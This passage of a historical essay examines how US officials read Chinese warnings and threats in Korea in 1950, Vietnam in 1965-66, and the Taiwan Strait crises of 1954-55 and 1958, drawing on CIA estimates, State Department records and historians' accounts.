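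American officials were just as wary of the Chinese Nationalists, whose warnings Cohen considers, in retrospect, the best of all. The Nationalists wanted a war between Washington and Beijing, and some of the intelligence they passed on had originally come from the Americans. An analyst who believed every warning from Taipei would have been wrong very often.

A trusted messenger, or the direct channel that the standard advice recommends, would have removed only some of the doubt. Zhou had also warned the United States in public, and officials who read his speeches for themselves still thought he was bluffing. Kirk called the October warning a ploy. James Wilkinson, the consul general in Hong Kong, thought Beijing wanted to pose as the champion of Asian nationalism. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said it would be "sheer madness" for China to enter the war. He believed he and Truman had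 made clear that they had no designs on China, and he assumed Chinese leaders had understood this.

When a threat seems to be a bluff, it makes sense to show that it hasn't worked. On 6 October, Loy Henderson (1950), the US ambassador in New Delhi, reported telling a senior Indian official that "hesitation or equivocation" might encourage the Chinese to intervene (*The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State*). Once officials reasoned this way, a more forceful warning could easily have strengthened the case for pressing on.

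A few officials disagreed. Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs, told a colleague on 30 September that Chinese leaders might see the advance as a serious threat to their regime. On 3 October his office wrote that Zhou's threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia, thought it was probably a bluff but didn't want to test it. He suggested sending only South Korean troops north of the parallel, since Zhou had reportedly threatened to intervene only if American troops crossed it.

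Confidence in American power made this caution seem unnecessary. On Wake Island on 15 October, MacArthur told Truman that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu and that, without air cover, they would be "slaughtered". Cohen shows that this confidence rested partly on evidence from the summer's fighting. Analysts in Tokyo had found that air attacks cut North Korean divisions to as little as a tenth of the supplies they needed, and they expected the same to happen to the Chinese.

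The Chinese army had few trucks and little artillery, so it moved at night, infiltrated and attacked at close range. It had no radios below regimental level, which left little for the Americans to intercept, and its camouflage hid more than two-thirds of the force in Korea. The lack of equipment that MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo had counted as a weakness helped the army achieve surprise.

### The CIA's estimate and its later study

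Truman had asked for an estimate before the Wake Island meeting. The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), dated 12 October, set out the reasons for and against full-scale Chinese intervention. China might intervene for the prestige of a victory, to avoid a border with a Western-style democracy, and to protect the power stations on the Yalu that supplied Manchuria. But it also feared war with the United States, hoped for a seat at the UN and needed Soviet air and naval cover, and in the analysts' view the best moment to intervene had passed. They also thought that secret aid to North Korea would bring China most of the benefits at much less risk. They concluded that, "barring a Soviet decision for global war", full-scale intervention was "not probable in 1950". The intelligence branches of the State Department, army, navy and air force agreed.

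The list is sensible, and several items on it did worry Chinese leaders. Its weak point is the phrase about a Soviet decision. The analysts assumed that a large Chinese intervention would start a world war, that Moscow would therefore make the choice, and that Moscow did not want a world war. They were right about what Moscow wanted. Rose notes that Stalin also feared a general war and asked Mao not to launch a large offensive against the Americans. But the analysts were wrong to assume that Moscow's reluctance determined what China would do.

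The CIA's own historians (CIA, 1955) reviewed its reporting from September to December 1950 and concluded that the agency had been aware of the threat throughout and had left no doubt that China could intervene with powerful force. But it had often misread signs that China intended to do so, mainly because it misjudged Soviet and Chinese strategy, and the tenor of its reports had suggested that China would not intervene. The agency misread these signs despite having gathered more than 500 relevant reports from its own sources between July and November.

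The historians also noticed that China's delay had misled the analysts. China did not intervene when UN forces landed at Inchon, when they crossed the parallel, or apparently when they approached the Yalu, and each time the CIA seemed surer that it never would. But preparing an army for war takes weeks, and Cohen suggests that North Korea's sudden defeat surprised the Chinese and forced them to delay. The agreed estimate of 12 October then made it awkward for analysts to depart from it without a formal revision.

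The analysts also failed to foresee that China would send whole armies as "volunteers" and that the United States would tacitly accept the fiction. They knew that China might send volunteers, but pictured them as reinforcements for North Korean units. The fiction allowed the two countries to fight a large war in Korea without declaring one, a possibility the analysts had left out when they equated intervention with world war.

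Even after the Chinese attacked, the CIA was slow to adjust its estimates. On 1 November it told Truman that 15,000 to 20,000 Chinese troops were in Korea, chiefly to protect the power stations. Its *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), dated 8 November in FRUS, raised the figure to between 30,000 and 40,000. Cohen estimates that about 180,000 had crossed into Korea by the end of October.

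Who deserves the blame is still disputed. Rose faults the CIA for believing that Moscow directed every communist government, and MacArthur's command for believing that no Asian army could stand up to it. Thomas Patton, who had worked on the subject in the early 1950s, replied in *A Personal Perspective* (2002) that this criticism was unbalanced and unjust to the analysts. Cohen's explanation is the most useful for judging the warnings because he separates whether China would fight from how well it would fight, which officials in 1950 tended to treat as one question. Officials in Washington were mainly wrong about whether China would fight, and MacArthur's command in Tokyo was mainly wrong about how well.

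### What Mao decided, and when

On 4 August Mao told the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leading body, that an American victory in Korea would threaten China and that China would have to help North Korea. Two days after the Inchon landing, a group of Chinese intelligence and logistics officers arrived in North Korea to begin preparations. Up to this point Mao seems to have been getting ready to intervene without having committed himself to it.

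Rose writes that Mao cabled Stalin on 2 October to say that China would intervene. Russian archives opened in the 1990s contain a different message from the same days, in which Mao told Stalin that China would hold back for now because its troops were poorly equipped and a war with the United States would upset its plans for recovery. Many historians now think Mao drafted the first message but never sent it. If so, he was still hesitating, or at least bargaining for better Soviet terms, when Zhou gave Panikkar the warning.

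The leadership met again on 4 and 5 October. According to Cohen, some of Mao's colleagues resisted, but he persuaded them to accept a war with the United States. The command went to Peng Dehuai, a veteran general. These meetings took place after Truman had authorised the advance and South Korean troops had crossed the parallel, but two days before American troops did. China therefore decided in principle to fight before seeing whether the United States would heed the warning, though it could still have reversed the decision and nearly did.

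Mao had asked for Soviet supplies and for Soviet aircraft to cover his troops, and Stalin refused. Rose dates the refusal to 8 October; other historians place it a few days later, when Zhou visited Stalin on the Black Sea. Because his troops would lack air cover, Mao halted preparations and called his colleagues together again. On 13 October, in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950), Mao reported that they all still thought it advantageous to send the army to Korea. He wrote that in the first phase it could concentrate on the South Koreans, whom he called "puppet troops" and was confident of beating.

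Stalin then relented and provided supplies on credit. He also moved air units to defend Chinese territory, though not to protect Chinese troops deep inside Korea. The CIA's analysts were therefore right on 12 October to list the lack of Soviet air cover as an obstacle, but within a day Mao had decided to go ahead without it.

### Could the war have been avoided?

If Truman and his advisers had believed Zhou, they might have stopped, because the order of 27 September allowed MacArthur to go north only if China seemed unlikely to intervene. That condition would not have been met, and there would have been a strong case for Johnson's proposal to send only South Koreans.

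There is also evidence that American officials could have believed Zhou's warning and still advanced past the parallel, because they expected to win. On 9 October, about a week after the warning, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to keep fighting even if Chinese troops appeared, as long as he judged that he had a reasonable chance of success, and he was certain that he did. Acheson and the Joint Chiefs also feared that if they stopped at the parallel, North Korea would rebuild its army and invade again.

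To deter American leaders, China would have had to convince them that it could fight well, but showing its strength would have made a surprise attack harder. Its visible build-up in Manchuria supported Zhou's warning. Once the PLA entered Korea, however, it hid so well that MacArthur lacked the evidence most likely to have made him stop.

Historians disagree about whether China would have stayed out of the war if the Americans had halted at the 38th parallel. Allen Whiting argued in *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), which he based mainly on Chinese newspapers and broadcasts, that Chinese leaders entered reluctantly. They feared a hostile power on their border, he wrote, and fought only after trying diplomacy and warnings. If he is right, a halt had a good chance of keeping China out.

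In *Threats, Assurances, and the Last Chance for Peace* (1992), Thomas Christensen draws on Mao's telegrams to argue that the United States might have prevented war with China by stopping at the 38th parallel, but not by stopping further north. Once American forces had crossed the parallel, Mao intended to drive them off the peninsula because he expected that an American army left in North Korea would threaten China indefinitely. A buffer zone along the Yalu would only have given him time to prepare.

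Chen Jian is more pessimistic in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994). He argues that Mao wanted to secure the border, but also to revive revolutionary enthusiasm at home and restore China's standing in the world by defeating the strongest imperialist power. Mao had leaned towards war since the summer, and Chen sees little chance that anything Washington did in the autumn would have kept China out.

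China's conduct after it entered the war supports Chen and Christensen over the view that its intervention was limited and defensive. Captured documents and memoirs indicate that the November offensive aimed to annihilate the UN forces and restore communist control of Korea. According to the Wilson Center's summary of a 13 December telegram, Zhou told his envoys at the UN that the 38th parallel no longer existed. But China was winning by then, and governments often want more when they are winning, so his words in December are weak evidence of what he would have accepted in September.

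The hesitation of early October is harder to fit into Chen's account. If Mao had been set on war whatever the Americans did, it is difficult to see why his colleagues had to debate it twice and why Stalin's refusal nearly stopped him. In August Mao had tied intervention to an American victory. If UN forces had halted at the parallel and left a North Korean government in Pyongyang, his more cautious colleagues would have had a much better argument against intervening. Mao might have overruled them anyway, and a halt would have done nothing about the Seventh Fleet. Still, Christensen's position fits the dates best. There was a real chance of peace until about the first week of October, though nobody can say how large it was, and it shrank quickly afterwards.

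American officials at the time, and some historians since, have wondered whether China attacked and then withdrew in November as a last signal to stay away from the Yalu. In *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea*, a draft memorandum of 7 November, John Davies (1950) considered whether Beijing was making a token show of force in the hope of a negotiated buffer zone, and whether its intervention was "essentially a bluff". General J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, suggested that MacArthur stop five miles short of the border.

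Cohen doubts it was a signal. Peng wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately appeared weak to make the enemy arrogant and lure them deeper, and three more Chinese armies crossed the Yalu during and after the first attacks. Memoirs can make a commander's plans look tidier than they were, but the reinforcements are hard to explain if Beijing was offering a truce. On 11 November, in *China's Statement to U.N. On the Illegal MacArthur Report*, Zhou (1950) also refused an invitation to join a Security Council discussion of MacArthur's complaint about Chinese intervention. A halt in November would probably have spared many of the soldiers who died that winter by leaving them in stronger positions, but there is little reason to think it would have ended the war.

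### Vietnam, 1965–66

Officials who had dismissed Zhou's warning about Korea were less willing to dismiss him again. When he issued a warning over Indochina in February 1951, Penfield (1951) reported from the US embassy in London that British diplomats mostly took it for propaganda but were uneasy that this time, too, he "may really mean what he says".

The stronger test came in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson began bombing North Vietnam and sending combat troops to the South. China again bordered a communist state at war with the United States, and Zhou again looked for someone to carry a message. In April he asked Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, to tell Johnson that China would not start a war with the United States, that it meant what it said and that it was prepared. He added that if the Americans bombed China, they should not expect the war to stay limited. Johnson postponed Ayub's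 visit to Washington before Ayub could deliver the message, so at the end of May the Chinese foreign minister gave it to the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing, and London passed it on.

This time Washington took the danger seriously. Johnson's advisers had lived through the Korean War, and several, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, had been in the State Department when it dismissed Panikkar's warning. The administration ruled out invading North Vietnam, told Beijing that it did not seek to destroy the Hanoi government, and generally kept its bombers out of a strip 25 to 30 nautical miles deep along the Chinese border. From the summer of 1965, China sent anti-aircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam, more than 300,000 over the following years, but it sent no armies to fight Americans in the South. Neither government publicized what these troops were doing. This tacit limit,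 which both sides observed without formally agreeing to it, survived accidental clashes between American and Chinese aircraft.

Vietnam resembles Korea in 1950 closely enough to suggest that believing China's warning made a difference. In both cases Beijing warned Washington through a third country not to send troops into a neighbouring communist state. Most American officials thought the Korean warning was a bluff, and the two countries fought. When officials believed the warning over Vietnam, they kept ground troops out of the North and avoided a second war with China.

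Other conditions had also changed by 1965. American and Chinese ambassadors had been meeting in Warsaw for years. China had tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, and its quarrel with Moscow made Soviet help in a war with the United States less certain, which gave Beijing its own reasons for restraint. The memory of heavy casualties in Korea also influenced both sides, and China's warnings were credible in 1965 partly because it had carried out its threat in 1950.

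American aims also differed. In October 1950 Truman wanted to unify Korea, so heeding Zhou would have meant giving up a victory that seemed only weeks away. Johnson wanted to preserve South Vietnam and had no plan to conquer the North, so he had much less to give up by believing the warning. He might have stayed out of North Vietnam even if Zhou had never sent one.

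## The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55: nuclear threats over the offshore islands

The Korean armistice of July 1953 left the Taiwan dispute unresolved, with the US Seventh Fleet still in the strait and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still on Taiwan. By March 1955 American leaders were talking publicly about using nuclear weapons against China, which had none, to defend offshore islands that President Dwight Eisenhower did not consider militarily important.

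### The shelling of Jinmen and the defence treaty

During the Korean War, Eisenhower encouraged the Nationalists to raid the mainland coast from the offshore islands, and they continued the raids after the armistice. According to *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), which draws on Chinese and Soviet records, the PLA's commanders decided in the summer of 1954 to stop the raids by taking the islands. They planned to start with the Dachen group, some 200 miles north of Taiwan, rather than Jinmen, where the Nationalists were strongest. They did not plan to attack Taiwan itself because they lacked the ships and aircraft.

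Mao also wanted to prevent a defence treaty that Washington and Taipei were discussing, because he feared it would make Taiwan's separation permanent. In July the Chinese leadership told Zhou Enlai that a loud campaign to "liberate Taiwan" would help keep the two from forming an alliance. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, warned that the United States would make an enemy of 600 million Chinese if it signed such a treaty.

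On 3 September 1954 Chinese artillery opened fire on Jinmen. *The Acting Secretary of Defense (Anderson) to the President* told Eisenhower that about 60 guns were firing, two American advisers were dead and some 50,000 Nationalist troops were on the island. *The Ambassador in the Republic of China (Rankin)* put the Nationalist dead from the first bombardment at about 30.

American officials had to guess what the shelling meant. CIA analysts thought Beijing was testing whether the United States would defend the larger islands (the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin*). Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, thought Beijing had timed the shelling to disturb a conference in Manila, where Washington was about to found a Southeast Asian alliance (the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Philippines*). Both ideas were reasonable, but neither Smith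 nor the analysts mentioned the treaty with Taipei.

Chiang had just spent much of a five-hour conversation pleading with John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, for that treaty, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 214th Meeting of the National Security Council*. Dulles advised him to reconsider, because the president might feel less free to act under a treaty than under the existing orders to the Seventh Fleet. Dulles nevertheless signed the treaty on 2 December.

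The shelling probably helped to change his mind. Dulles wanted the UN Security Council to tell both sides to leave the islands as they were. Chiang hated the idea, and a treaty was the obvious way to get him to tolerate it. Mao's campaign therefore seems to have hastened the treaty, which he had hoped to prevent.

The treaty committed the United States to defend only Taiwan and the Pescadores, an island group in the strait, and left any other territory to later negotiation. In an accompanying exchange of letters, the Nationalists accepted that they needed American consent to attack the mainland. Eisenhower told the Senate that the treaty was "defensive and mutual in character" (*Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China*). Even so, Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA and the secretary of state's brother, described the Chinese reaction as "very bitter" in a briefing that the State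 Department later published. Beijing accused the Americans of planning to occupy Taiwan indefinitely, a complaint that a promise to restrain Chiang did not address.

### Keeping both sides guessing

The National Security Council, made up of the president and his senior advisers, had met in Denver on 12 September to discuss what to do if China tried to capture Jinmen. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the heads of the navy and air force wanted to defend it. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief, thought Taiwan could do without it. Radford admitted that American forces could not hold Jinmen without attacking the mainland. Eisenhower replied that this would be war, and that Congress would have grounds to impeach him if he started one without its approval.

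Dulles called the choice "a horrible dilemma". If the United States fought for the islands, most of the world and many Americans would condemn it. If it let the islands go, he thought the damage could spread from Taiwan to Korea, Japan and the Philippines. Vice President Richard Nixon suggested announcing no decision. The intelligence agencies had concluded that China would probably not risk an attack while it was unsure of the American response, so Nixon wanted to "play poker". Dulles agreed that it would be disastrous if anyone got the impression that Washington had decided either way.

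Eisenhower had reason to be vague. A public promise to defend Jinmen would have committed him to go to war over it and encouraged Chiang to send more troops there, while a public refusal would have invited China to take it. But vagueness works only if the other side guesses cautiously, and Beijing could test the American position in small steps.

On January 18, 1955, the PLA landed on Yijiangshan, a small island near the Dachens that the treaty did not cover. By the next day it had overwhelmed about 1,100 defenders. Eisenhower decided not to fight for the Dachens and pressed Chiang to leave them. Chiang was furious, and in return for leaving he extracted a promise that the United States would help defend Jinmen and Mazu. Washington asked Moscow to get the Chinese to hold their fire, and in February the Seventh Fleet evacuated the Nationalists from the Dachens without a fight.

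Congress had by then passed the Formosa Resolution, named after the usual Western word for Taiwan. Only three members of each house voted against it, and Eisenhower signed it on 29 January. It authorised him to use force to protect Taiwan, the Pescadores and "related positions and territories", without naming Jinmen or Mazu. Chiang had expected a public pledge to defend them, but Eisenhower would give him only the private one.

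In *To the Nuclear Brink* (1988), Gordon Chang stresses this private promise in reply to Eisenhower's admirers, who had praised his vagueness as a way of keeping his options open. Chang argues that the president had secretly committed himself and had come closer to nuclear war than the public or most historians realised. If Chang is right, the promise could not deter Mao, who had never heard it, but it could still bring the United States into a war if he attacked.

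It did not do much for Chiang either, because Eisenhower wanted quiet in the strait and Chiang wanted to return to the mainland. Eisenhower thought Chiang could do that only if there was a general uprising in China. A war between China and the United States would have improved Chiang's chances. Chiang kept a large share of his best troops on the offshore islands, and the more men he put there, the harder it became for Washington to let the islands fall.

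Eisenhower never quite accepted the argument for holding the offshore islands. In March 1955, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 240th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he said he could not see what Jinmen and Mazu had to do with the Nationalist army's hopes of going home. Radford explained that soldiers on the islands were in actual contact with the enemy, which kept the hope alive. Eisenhower had told the council the previous September that once American prestige was involved somewhere, "we can't get out", and by March it was involved in Jinmen.

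### The threats of March 1955

Dulles returned from a tour of Asia on 6 March more pessimistic. He told Eisenhower that the United States could not stand by while China crushed the Nationalists on Jinmen and Mazu, and that defending the islands "would require the use of atomic weapons". According to Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*, Eisenhower agreed. On 10 March Dulles told the council that there was "at least an even chance" the United States would have to fight in the area. Radford said that the Joint Chiefs had always assumed they would use atomic weapons, and that the United States lacked the air bases to attack China effectively with conventional bombs.

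By then Dulles had begun to say some of this in public. In a broadcast on 8 March he spoke of "new and powerful weapons of precision" that could destroy military targets without endangering civilians elsewhere. He returned to the subject at a press conference on 15 March. Eisenhower said that American forces could use atomic weapons "as you would use a bullet", a remark that RealClearHistory's *Nuclear Brinksmanship in Taiwan Strait* (2016) dates to 16 March. On 17 March Nixon told an audience in Chicago that "tactical atomic explosives are now conventional".

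Dulles was speaking to Americans as well as to Beijing. He had warned the council that public opinion might one day keep them from using the weapons on which all their plans depended, and he wanted to change that opinion, perhaps within a month or two. The statements are more alarming than an ordinary bluff because he was preparing the public for something he thought might happen.

His public statements were also misleading. In March he said that the new weapons offered victory on the battlefield without harm to civilians. A few weeks later, at a lunch with members of Congress, he said that fallout "might kill many thousands of Chinese". In early April he drafted a memo warning that in some winds the people of Jinmen, and even of Taiwan, might not be safe from the fallout. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* quotes all three statements.

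It is hard to judge how close Eisenhower came to giving the order, partly because he was deliberately obscure. He recalled in his memoirs that when his staff urged him to say nothing about the islands at one press conference, he told them not to worry, because he would confuse the reporters if the question came up. In late March Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the navy, privately told journalists to expect a Chinese attack by mid-April. Eisenhower was annoyed, and wrote in his diary that he thought war was less imminent than many of his associates believed.

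He still expected China to be ready to attack soon. Aerial photographs showed new roads and airfields on the Chinese coast, which he, Dulles and Radford saw as signs that the PLA could attack the offshore islands by late April. Dulles was also convinced that China was determined to capture Taiwan itself. But on 5 March Mao had told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that preparing to capture Jinmen and Mazu might take three or four years. Mao was in no hurry, because he thought the tension embarrassed the Americans and divided them from their allies.

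He was right about the allies. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, March 28, 1955* records Dulles complaining that Britain would no longer support his plan for the Security Council. But Mao seems to have had little idea how dangerous the tension had become. By then the Joint Chiefs had chosen targets for nuclear strikes along the coast from Ningbo to Guangzhou.

The Nationalists might also have attacked first. On 8 April General William Chase, who led the American military advisers on Taiwan, recommended letting them bomb Chinese airfields. Hoover had already warned, in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)*, that Chiang's efforts to hold the islands could draw the United States into a fight "whether it liked it or not". Eisenhower and Dulles decided to wait, because a conference of Asian and African governments was about to open at Bandung in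 Indonesia and they doubted that China would attack before it ended. Eisenhower accepted that waiting was a military risk, but he didn't want to be the aggressor. Downing (2026), in *Risk Decision Making and Intertemporal Choice*, argues that domestic and political pressures can push presidents towards risky military options that promise to end a crisis quickly. Eisenhower resisted that pressure, and two weeks later Zhou gave him a way out of the crisis.

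### Bandung and Geneva

On 23 April Zhou said at Bandung that "the Chinese people do not want to have war with the United States" and offered to negotiate. Some officials in Washington were dismissive. Hoover called one of Zhou's statements "merely a press release" and advised Eisenhower not to respond directly. Dulles was more interested, and told Eisenhower that the administration should be ready to welcome a ceasefire proposal. He thought friendly governments at the conference had softened Beijing's mood.

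Radford reached Taipei two days after Zhou's offer to persuade Chiang to leave Jinmen and Mazu. Chiang refused, saying that if he withdrew, "even a child would not believe" that the Americans would help him hold Taiwan. In return for a withdrawal, as Chang describes, the Americans had been ready to blockade some 500 miles of the Chinese coast until Beijing gave up the idea of taking Taiwan by force. A blockade is an act of war, and this one would have begun just as Zhou was asking for talks. Chiang's refusal may have prevented a clash between the United States and China, though he would probably have welcomed one.

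The shelling died down in May, and on 1 August 1955 the two governments opened ambassadorial talks in Geneva. China sent Wang Bingnan, its ambassador to Poland, and the United States sent U. Alexis Johnson, who in 1950 had not wanted to test whether Zhou was bluffing about Korea. Washington had modest aims for the talks. In a 1966 interview cited in the State Department's published records, Johnson said Dulles had told him to keep them going as long as possible.

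In September the ambassadors agreed to let civilians stranded in each other's countries go home. They made no progress on Taiwan. According to the State Department, Dulles had told Eisenhower in March that China would only have to renounce taking the island by force. He did not insist that Beijing drop its claim to it. But Beijing regarded Taiwan as a domestic matter and would not promise a foreign government never to use force there. The talks continued anyway, later moving to Warsaw, and gave the two governments their first regular direct channel.

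### Why there was no war

Many American officials believed that their nuclear threats had stopped a Chinese attack. The best evidence for some kind of deterrence comes from Mao. In his letter of 5 March he told Khrushchev that even once the PLA was ready, an attack on Jinmen and Mazu would depend on where American forces were, and that he would not move against Taiwan while they were there. His published papers include an order from August 1954 to attack the Dachens only after making certain that no American forces were operating nearby. In December he asked whether to delay the landing on Yijiangshan because the US Navy was exercising off the coast. He took by force only islands that Washington had not promised to defend.

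CIA analysts had reached a similar view within days of the first shelling, when they wrote in the *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1954) of 7 September that they doubted China would soon invade Jinmen against strong American naval and air forces. A defender of nuclear deterrence can add that these forces depended on nuclear weapons, as Radford kept pointing out, so a Chinese leader who feared them had reason to fear a nuclear attack too.

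However, Mao explained his restraint in a letter to Khrushchev three days before Dulles's March broadcast. In the same letter, he said he hoped to use the Bandung conference to open discussions about Taiwan. The March threats may have strengthened his caution, but they can't have been the origin of either the restraint or the offer to talk. The evidence that American ships and aircraft near the islands deterred Mao is therefore much stronger than the evidence that American speeches about atomic weapons did.

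A second explanation is that Mao did not want a war for Taiwan. *Mao Zedong and the Taiwan Strait Crises* takes this view of both crises of the 1950s, and so does *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I*, which concludes that the nuclear threats were neither necessary nor effective. The case is strong for Taiwan itself, because the PLA could not get an army across the strait. It is weaker for Jinmen and Mazu, which Mao did hope to gain eventually, and he may have limited his aims there because the Seventh Fleet was in the way. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* was also written to warn against new American low-yield nuclear weapons, and its conclusion is stronger than the evidence about the islands supports.

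Chang and He (1993) conclude in *Absence of War in the United States-China Confrontation over Quemoy and Matsu* that the absence of war was "due more to good luck than to effective deterrence" (quoted in the China Project's *The Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1954-55 and specter of nuclear war*, 2020). Suppose the PLA had been stronger in March 1955 and, encouraged by its success at Yijiangshan, had landed on Mazu. Beijing would have had good reason to expect another American retreat. But Eisenhower had promised Chiang to defend Mazu and had just agreed that doing so would require nuclear weapons. He might have changed his mind at the last moment, but Beijing could not have counted on it.

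The United States and China avoided war over the offshore islands largely through luck. Each had misjudged what the other would do about the islands, but neither acted on its misjudgement before the talks began. Luck mattered less for Taiwan itself, which China could not have invaded whatever Washington said.

### China's decision to build the bomb

On 15 January 1955 Mao and his colleagues approved a nuclear weapons programme. Scientists brought a piece of Chinese uranium ore to the meeting and showed the leaders how it set off a Geiger counter. In the following months the party collected signatures on a petition to abolish nuclear weapons, and at Bandung Zhou condemned American nuclear threats without mentioning that China now intended to build its own bomb.

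Historians often list Mao's decision to build nuclear weapons among the harmful consequences of the crisis. John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) traces it to a series of American nuclear threats, in Korea and then in the strait. The best-known threats cannot have caused it, since Dulles, Eisenhower and Nixon made them two months later. Mao also made the decision three days before the landing on Yijiangshan and two weeks before Eisenhower signed the Formosa Resolution.

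Earlier threats are a more plausible cause. President Truman had spoken publicly of using the bomb in Korea in November 1950, and Eisenhower prepared to use it there in 1953. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* reports that this experience led Chinese leaders to look more seriously into building nuclear weapons. In January 1954 Dulles announced that the United States would rely on "massive retaliatory power" to contain communism, and by the end of that year Washington had signed the treaty with Taipei and was moving nuclear weapons to Okinawa. A Chinese leader could easily have concluded that he needed a bomb before the speeches of March.

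Mao also had other reasons for wanting a bomb. He asked Khrushchev for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954, a month after the shelling began. Khrushchev discouraged him, but Moscow was willing to share civilian nuclear technology. Chinese geologists had found uranium that autumn. Britain already had a bomb and France was working towards one, though neither had faced an American threat. China would probably have wanted one even without the threats, for its standing in the world and to avoid depending on Moscow. The threats of 1955 more likely mattered afterwards, when they gave Mao a good argument for continuing to fund an expensive programme that took almost ten years and survived the loss of Soviet help.

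## The Taiwan Strait, 1958: bombardment, naval escorts and the Warsaw talks

The ambassadorial talks that followed the first crisis lapsed in December 1957. In August 1958 the PLA tried to cut off Jinmen, where Chiang Kai-shek had stationed about a third of his combat troops. American warships escorted supply ships to the island for a month, within range of Chinese guns, but the PLA gunners and the American ships never fired at each other.

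### From the bombardment to the first convoy

American marines landed in Lebanon on 15 July 1958, and two days later Chinese leaders decided to shell Jinmen. They meant to begin on 25 July, but Mao put it off. After a sleepless night he wrote to his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, that he had often planned too quickly and so had sometimes miscalculated. The letter is one of 18 documents that the Cold War International History Project published in English, together with a memoir by Wu Lengxi, who edited the People's Daily and attended several of the leadership's meetings. Wu is unreliable on details (he wrongly says that more than 10,000 guns opened fire, and that they did so at noon), but the documents support much of what he reports about Mao's reasoning.

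Chinese guns opened fire at 6.30 in the evening of 23 August. Their first target was a ceremony for Taiwan's visiting defence minister, and senior officers of the garrison were among the dead. Morton Halperin, a Harvard political scientist who wrote two histories of the crisis for the RAND Corporation in 1966, puts the opening bombardment at about 40,000 shells. Taiwan's official count for the 44 days to early October is about 470,000. Taiwanese accounts put the dead on the islands at about 80 civilians and several hundred soldiers, while Chinese losses are less certain. Artillery and torpedo boats kept all supplies from reaching the islands for two weeks.

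Washington had left its intentions vague, as it had in 1955. On 22 August officials just below the president agreed that the United States should help defend the islands, and that Dulles should hint at this in a published exchange of letters with a congressman. The shelling began the next day. Halperin considers this the main American failure of communication in the crisis. No senior American officials seriously considered giving up Jinmen, but Beijing had good reason to think that they might.

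American signals then became clearer. White House meetings approved reinforcements for the Pacific on 25 August and naval escorts for Nationalist supply ships on 29 August. By Mao's count, six American aircraft carriers, three heavy cruisers and 40 destroyers eventually gathered near Taiwan. On 4 September Dulles pointed out in a statement, reprinted in *The Communist Threat in the Taiwan Area* (1958), that Beijing had never governed Taiwan, Jinmen or Mazu. Washington also announced that Taiwan's security had become increasingly tied to Jinmen's, and Dulles went further in a briefing for reporters.

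On the same day, Beijing claimed territorial waters 12 miles wide, which included all the offshore islands. On 6 September Zhou Enlai publicly offered to resume the ambassadorial talks. The first escorted convoy sailed the next morning.

### The three-mile line

The US Navy escorted the supply ships to a point three miles off Jinmen, and the Nationalists took the cargo in from there. CIMSEC's *Working with Dulles*, an account by one of his officials, says that Washington and Taipei also agreed not to fly their aircraft over the mainland. This ruled out bombing the guns that were stopping the supplies.

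Chinese gunners held their fire when the first convoy landed. On 8 September they let a second one reach the beach, waited two hours, and then shelled it so heavily that the Nationalists unloaded nothing. An order of 11 September allowed the gunners to hit Nationalist transports in the harbour and the people unloading them if American ships anchored three miles outside Liaoluo Bay, where the convoys landed. They were to spare every ship outside the harbour, American or Nationalist.

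The order was fairly easy to follow because it depended on a ship's position. A gunner several miles away might misread a ship's flag, but he could more easily see whether the ship had entered the harbour. The American limit of three miles also depended on position. It was the width of territorial sea that the United States then recognised, so any naval officer would have known the distance and understood why a ship might stop there.

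Each side could watch what the other did without knowing its orders. Observers on the Chinese coast could see the escorts stop, and American officers could see the shells landing on the beach rather than on their ships. After a few convoys, both sides had decent evidence of a rule that nobody had negotiated. Halperin thinks this is typical of limited wars, in which both sides come to see an operation, after even a short time, as the most they can do without provoking a much larger crisis.

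The 12-mile claim never became a limit of this kind, because the escorts crossed that line whenever they sailed to Jinmen. Beijing responded with formal warnings. Mao later told Wu Lengxi these warnings had kept American ships out of the 12-mile zone, which is hard to reconcile with his army's order about ships anchored three miles from the harbour.

On 13 September Mao suggested firing 200 to 300 scattered shells a day, especially at night, into the area within three miles of Liaoluo Bay. The American escorts waited at about the edge of that area. Mao wanted the gunners to calibrate their weapons by day, but a small mistake could still have put a shell into a destroyer. In October he recalled that some shells had landed near American ships and frightened their crews into turning round.

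If a shell had hit an American ship, the captain would have had no quick way to tell whether a gunner had missed his target or Mao had changed his mind. The guns were on the mainland, so silencing them would have meant attacking China. Ye Fei, the general in charge of the bombardment, recalled in his memoirs that Mao told him not to fire back without orders even if an American ship fired first. Washington could not have known that, and it is far from clear that American commanders would have been as patient if the Chinese had fired first.

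The Nationalists could also have broken the arrangement deliberately. They kept asking for permission to bomb the mainland, and some American officials suspected them of holding back on supplying Jinmen so that the United States would have to do more. The evidence for that suspicion is mixed. The first landing was so clumsy that the American command on Taiwan wanted to suspend the convoys to allow time for practice, and the Nationalists refused. But they were unloading in rough seas and under fire, which would have slowed even a more capable navy.

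A Nationalist air raid on the mainland might not have led to war at once, because Mao had left himself time to decide how to respond. In July he had told Peng that even if the other side attacked, China could wait a couple of days before striking back. In August he forbade his pilots to chase Nationalist aircraft beyond Jinmen and Mazu.

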